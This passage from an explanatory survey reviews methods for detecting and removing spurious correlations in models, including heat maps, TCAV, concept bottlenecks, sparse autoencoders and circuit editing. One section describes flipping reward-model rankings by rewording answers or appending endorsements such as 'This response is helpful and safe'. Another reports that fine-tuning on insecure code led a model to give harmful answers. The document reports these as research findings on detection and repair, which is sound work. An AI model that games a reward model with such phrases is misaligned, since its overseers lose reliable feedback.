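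The procedure requires both the weights and the average squared error to stay constant, so it catches changes that the fast version of ICP misses. In the paper's experiments, it found more true causes than ICP while still controlling false ones. Its basic form still assumes exact readings. In the example where ICP wrongly identified energy as a cause, this procedure would too, because every subset without energy is unstable.

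It also matters whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, as in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, where the reviewer's opinion shaped the text. In *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to determine the direction from data with wrong labels. They group the inputs without using the labels, give each group its most common label, then flip more and more of the recorded labels. If the groups' labels disagree with the recorded ones equally often at every noise level, they conclude that the inputs cause the label. This assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about its effect. If people fell into a low-sodium and a high-sodium group, the groups would help predict high blood pressure even though sodium is a cause of it, so the method could get the direction wrong.

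IRM is now used mainly as a component of other systems. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) builds the IRM objective into a generator of counterfactual outcomes, and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) builds it into a method for editing what models of text and images have learned.

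*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) questions whether a model should discard every unstable input. It considers an outcome with two causes, one recorded and the other reflected only in a proxy, much as energy intake reflects the part of sodium intake that a noisy reading misses. When the unrecorded cause shifts between environments, no subset of the inputs is stable, and a method that requires stability falls back on predicting the overall average. In simulations, this did worse in every environment than using the recorded cause alone. The same fallback to the average occurred on real bike-sharing data. The proxy improved predictions as long as it remained reliable, so the proposed method decides for each environment whether to use it.

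*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) offers a compromise between the best predictor for the training data and the causal solution. Increasing one setting gives more weight to the differences between environments, which gradually moves the estimate towards the causal solution.

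## Looking for spurious features inside a model

Comparing datasets requires at least two, collected under suitably different conditions. A developer with one dataset and a trained model can examine the model instead, usually with an explanation method. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods reveal a spurious feature to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

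### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The hand models classified X-rays by bone age. The researchers added an artifact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of children before puberty. To check whether a model relied on the artifact, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to "before puberty". They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%.

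They then compared heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for hand X-rays and the tag. Guided backpropagation is one of the four attribution methods they tested.

| Maps compared | What a high score means | Guided backpropagation | Three other methods |
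|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the tag alone | the method finds a known artifact | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | the method gives no warning | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | false alarms are likely | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the tag alone | false alarms are likely | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |

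The heat maps highlighted the tag in models that used it and, less strongly, in models that ignored it. For dog photographs, the scores in the last row were 0.73 to 0.81, close to the 0.71 to 0.88 for real reliance. Areas that both maps leave blank may explain some of this similarity, but a user would still struggle to tell the two kinds of model apart.

If an image has no tag, a heat map can't highlight one. Three of the methods produced rather different maps for the two models on untagged images, but a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a difference between maps doesn't reveal that a tag is the cause. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, all the attribution methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

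Another method, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It missed the blur, and it could not distinguish spurious models from normal ones when it had only clinical concepts to test. A third method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For spurious models, more of the top-ranked images contained the artifact, even when the artifact was blur, but the user had to start from a test image that also contained it.

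The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had no warning about artifacts gave the spurious model a median of 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with any of the three methods, so explanations made them a little warier. With heat maps and TCAV, this wariness was specific to the spurious model, as the median for the normal model stayed at 4. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2.

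### Shortcuts that nobody named

In the hardest condition of this test, users didn't know what to look for, and the images they examined didn't contain it. Later studies have made progress on each problem separately.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training photographs. A heat map of a misclassified test photograph could not show the patch, because that photograph didn't contain it. Training feature attribution, which traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, did reveal the patch.

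In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for shortcuts without the user having to guess them. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then masked short stretches of each clip to find the tenth of the clip that mattered most to the prediction. Six audio-language models described those stretches, and another language model condensed the descriptions into a few concepts for each class. They kept a concept if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

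Four of the five classifiers had learned their shortcut. The one for liquids, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when women's speech accompanied the liquid and 0.58 when it didn't. The final concepts included the shortcut in three of these four cases. In the fourth, where wind accompanied birdsong, they included only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use ticking clocks to recognise dogs, and its concepts didn't include clocks.

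That fifth case is the only real check for false alarms. The researchers also trained classifiers on applause without laughter, and laughter didn't appear among their concepts, but it was unlikely to appear if the clips contained none. A better check would be to explain those classifiers using clips that do contain laughter, as Adebayo and colleagues did by showing tagged images to normal models.

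Warning signs can also appear during training. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured how many layers a network needs before its prediction for an image stops changing, by classifying the image at each layer according to the most similar training images. In one test, they joined each picture of clothing to a second picture that perfectly predicted the label. When the second picture was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than clothing, the network relied on it, and accuracy fell to 51% once the digit was blanked out. When it was a photograph of a plane or a car, which is harder to classify, accuracy without it was 99%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data was above 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the network's reliance on the digit.

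In their experiments, a cluster of images that settled in the first layers revealed the presence of the easy shortcut within two passes through the data. The measurement doesn't require the user to know the shortcut in advance, but it doesn't identify the shortcut either. An easy task with no shortcut would also produce such a cluster.

### Replacing words and retraining

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still be wrong about the world, as the two temperature models showed. Kaushik and colleagues proposed a test for whether highlighted words are the ones that should matter. It follows from their regression, in which noise in the true cause moved weight to the spurious feature and noise in the spurious feature moved it back. The test has three steps:

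1. Replace the highlighted words in the training texts with random words, retrain, and measure accuracy on similar texts and on texts from elsewhere.
2. Do the same with all the other words instead.
3. Compare the losses. If the highlighted words are causal, replacing them should do more harm elsewhere than at home, and replacing the others should do relatively little harm elsewhere, or even help.

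The researchers used 1,700 film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion, changing only what they had to. The changed words count as highlighted. A support vector machine (SVM), a fairly simple classifier, started at 87.8% accuracy on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. BERT is a pretrained language model. The table gives the change in percentage points after replacing all the words in question.

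| Words replaced | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by people | about −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All others | about −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction well. With BERT, replacing the other words also lowered accuracy on Yelp, though by much less than replacing the highlighted ones. The predicted pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with words chosen by a network's attention weights, which set how much each word counts, or by a gradient-based attribution method.

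The automatic methods may have described their models accurately despite that result. If a classifier relies on "horror" to recognise bad reviews, a faithful method should highlight "horror" and fail the test. Passing requires both a faithful explanation and a model that relies on the right words, so a failure doesn't show which was missing.

The test also needs texts from a setting where the spurious link no longer holds. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and opinion in book reviews may disappear in reviews of kitchen appliances but persist in reviews of audiobooks. The number of highlighted words matters too. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, many examples had more highlighted words than others, so replacing those words destroyed more of the text in these examples.

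*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) tests what an existing model relies on by adding noise to parts of images, without retraining the model. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and showed people the images that activated each neuron most. People judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the object. For the class "drake", adding noise to the regions such neurons responded to lowered a standard network's accuracy by over 40 percentage points, while adding noise to the bird lowered it by less than 5. The method doesn't require guessing the spurious features in advance, but people must be able to recognise them in a picture. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss signals that aren't tied to a particular place in the image.

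### When the named concepts are noisy

Another approach is to build a model whose reasoning is readable from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a grey back or an orange beak, and then uses only those predictions to identify the species of bird. A user can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and get a new answer. But the model learns these concepts from labels, which contain errors.

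Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped labels for 112 concepts in a dataset of 200 bird species. They also changed species labels at the same rate, but errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as both kinds of error together. The alignment score measures how well the model's internal representation of each concept matches the real concept.

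| Labels changed | Concepts correct | Alignment score | Species correct | Species correct after fixing every concept by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 84.3 | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 71.8 | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 58.4 | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy of 85.4% means the model gets about 16 concepts wrong per bird instead of 4. At 40% noise, the model was right 98.6% of the time on about three quarters of the concepts and 39.6% of the time on the rest, which is worse than guessing. This may be because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model trained on unreliable labels defaults to answering "absent". For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all among the badly affected ones.

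Correcting the concepts by hand can't fully repair the model, because the second step has also learned the wrong weights. For one sparrow, a grey back was among the most useful clues in the model trained on clean labels, but it counted for almost nothing in the model trained with 40% noise. The model still lists familiar concepts, so users have no obvious sign that the names no longer describe what it computes.

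Choosing which concepts to correct helps at moderate noise. At 20% noise, correcting five random concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five the model was least certain about raised it to 71.2%. Adding a training method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights raised accuracy to 75.2%, about what the clean model achieved without corrections. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 8.0%. The errors were random, and 40% is very heavy noise, but even 10% noise lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

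### Sparse autoencoders and reward models

Researchers can also look for concepts that a model has formed without anyone naming them. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of numbers, $h$, and each number usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the list as a much longer one, $z$, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds the original from it:

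$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimise $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term keeps the rebuilt list $\hat h$ close to the original $h$. The second penalises the total activity in $z$, which keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and it often responds to one recognisable thing, such as feminine pronouns.

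*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this to four reward models. The researchers took pairs of answers that a model had ranked correctly and changed them without changing their substance. In one test, a language model repeatedly rephrased the words the score was most sensitive to until the ranking flipped. In the other, the researchers added a warning to the end of the better answer and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe", to the end of the worse one. They kept only the pairs whose ranking flipped, so every reward model started at 0% accuracy on the changed pairs.

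To detect the changes, they trained a small classifier on the differences between the two answers' features, and another on the differences between the original numbers. They also tried two repairs. The first turns down the features that the changes activate most, and the second learns a correction to the score from all the features. The table shows the range across the four models on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

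| Change | Detected from original numbers | Detected from features | Ranked correctly after turning features down | Ranked correctly after learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 51–56% | 92–95% | 26–44% | 21–65% |
| Appended phrases | 69–79% | 94–98% | 25–61% | 81–100% |

The chance level for detection is 50%. Rewording was almost undetectable in the original numbers but easy to detect in the features. It was much harder to repair, probably because its effects are spread over many words, whereas an appended phrase is the same kind of signal each time. The learned correction also made the models misrank between 2% and 15% of the unchanged pairs that they had previously ranked correctly.

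The detection figures may overstate how much the features reveal about unstable rankings. The classifier compared original answers with ones a language model had rewritten, so it could have learned to recognise the rewriting. Rewordings that don't change the ranking would make a better comparison. The classifiers also learned from examples of the change they were meant to detect, so a user needs to know roughly what change to expect.

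Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. But an autoencoder has thousands of features to search, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that many will correlate with any given outcome by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 unrelated features with a 1% false positive rate, about 100 will appear related to the outcome.

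### Removing features from a circuit

A feature may be active without affecting the answer, so researchers also trace how features affect one another from layer to layer, producing a diagram called a *circuit*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method called SHIFT that uses these circuits. For example, a model that guesses people's professions from text may rely on their gender. A person reads through the features in the model's circuit and switches off those that respond to gender. The person doesn't need to predict which features will turn up, but has to judge which ones are irrelevant.

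Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate that judgement for image models. They look for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. This procedure found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had identified. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also found the graffiti feature in a circuit, starting from a picture known to contain graffiti.

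The rule depends on the pictures used to count how often a feature appears. Chen and colleagues combined three collections to reduce the effect of bias in any one of them. If bird feeders appeared in nearly every hummingbird picture in all three, the procedure would still classify them as causal. It would therefore miss the most consistent spurious features, which training most encourages the model to learn.

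They also traced two circuits in a model that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, one for pictures with water in the background and one for pictures with land. They then switched off the features that appeared in only one circuit. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 53% on waterbirds over land. Switching off random active features lowered accuracy on that group to 22%, so the gain depended on which features were switched off.

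This repair requires knowing that the background is the problem and which background each picture has. The reported results cover only birds over land, so part of the gain could come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird". Measuring accuracy on landbirds over water would show whether it does.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, need no such labels. They study *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower dataset. They fine-tune the model once and find the strongest single pattern in how each weight matrix changed, given by two unit vectors $u$ and $v$. They then discard the result and fine-tune again, removing that pattern from every adjustment $g$:

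$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the pattern is in $g$. The model keeps whatever it had already learned along that direction, but further training can't make it rely on that direction more.

In one test, they fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned right politically. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated topics, such as immigration, rose by 0.137 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.061 with their method. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with their method and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the original model's 1.69. In another test, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code made a larger model give harmful answers to 4.0% of unrelated questions. Their method reduced this to zero and kept 98% of the coding performance.

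Instead of labels, the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and more strongly than the task does. The second is that the task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. If the task is narrow and has the stronger effect, the strongest pattern may be the task itself. The researchers chose datasets where the assumptions were plausible and advise inspecting the pattern before removing it.

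Independent comparisons are less encouraging about repairs that need labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested several repairs on image tasks with few training examples and very strong spurious links. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but most of them needed labels showing which images contained the spurious feature. A tool that guesses these labels by grouping similar heat maps struggled with complex features and rare exceptions. The most consistent method needed no such labels and adds edited images that break the link, much as people's edited reviews did for text. The validation data also contained too few exceptions to choose a method's settings reliably.

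### What a negative result is worth

Each method can miss a spurious feature for a different reason, which depends on what its user has to supply.

| Method | What the user needs beforehand | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | images that contain the artifact | diffuse artifacts such as blur |
| TCAV | examples of the suspected concept | any concept not tested |
| Descriptions of sounds | clips that contain the shortcut | sounds that are hard to name |
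| Noising test | highlighted words, and texts from elsewhere | links that also hold elsewhere |
| Feature-based detector | examples of the change | other kinds of change |
| Chen and colleagues' search | pictures in which the spurious feature is rare | features that nearly always accompany the class |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method | a varied task and one dominant spurious factor | weak or scattered factors |

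The more often a method finds features that are really there, the more a negative result should reassure a developer. Suppose a developer thinks a model is as likely to have learned a shortcut as not. If a method finds three in four shortcuts and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 20%. If it finds only one in ten, the probability falls to 47%. Bolaños and colleagues found three in four, but their test included only four shortcuts, all of them distinct sounds. For blur, the detection rate of the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' test was probably closer to one in ten.

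A developer can estimate this rate by repeating the planted-artifact test on their own data, training a copy of the model with an artifact like the suspected one and checking whether the method finds it. Circuit methods need this check too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different analysis choices can give different circuits for the same model and task, so a feature missing from one circuit might appear in another. Chen and colleagues' circuits also only indirectly capture attention, the part of the network that moves information between regions of an image.

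Someone who suspects a specific spurious feature can learn more by altering it in the input than from an explanation of the model's prediction. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which models relied on spurious features. If adding a hospital tag almost never changes the prediction, the model does not rely much on that tag, though it may rely on something else.

Even a complete and accurate account of a model's features would not reveal every non-robust dependency. In 2007, someone inspecting a model trained on the Boston hospital's records could have found that it relied on item 211, the heart rate. A clinician would have approved of this, but nothing inside the model could have shown that the hospital was about to replace its software.
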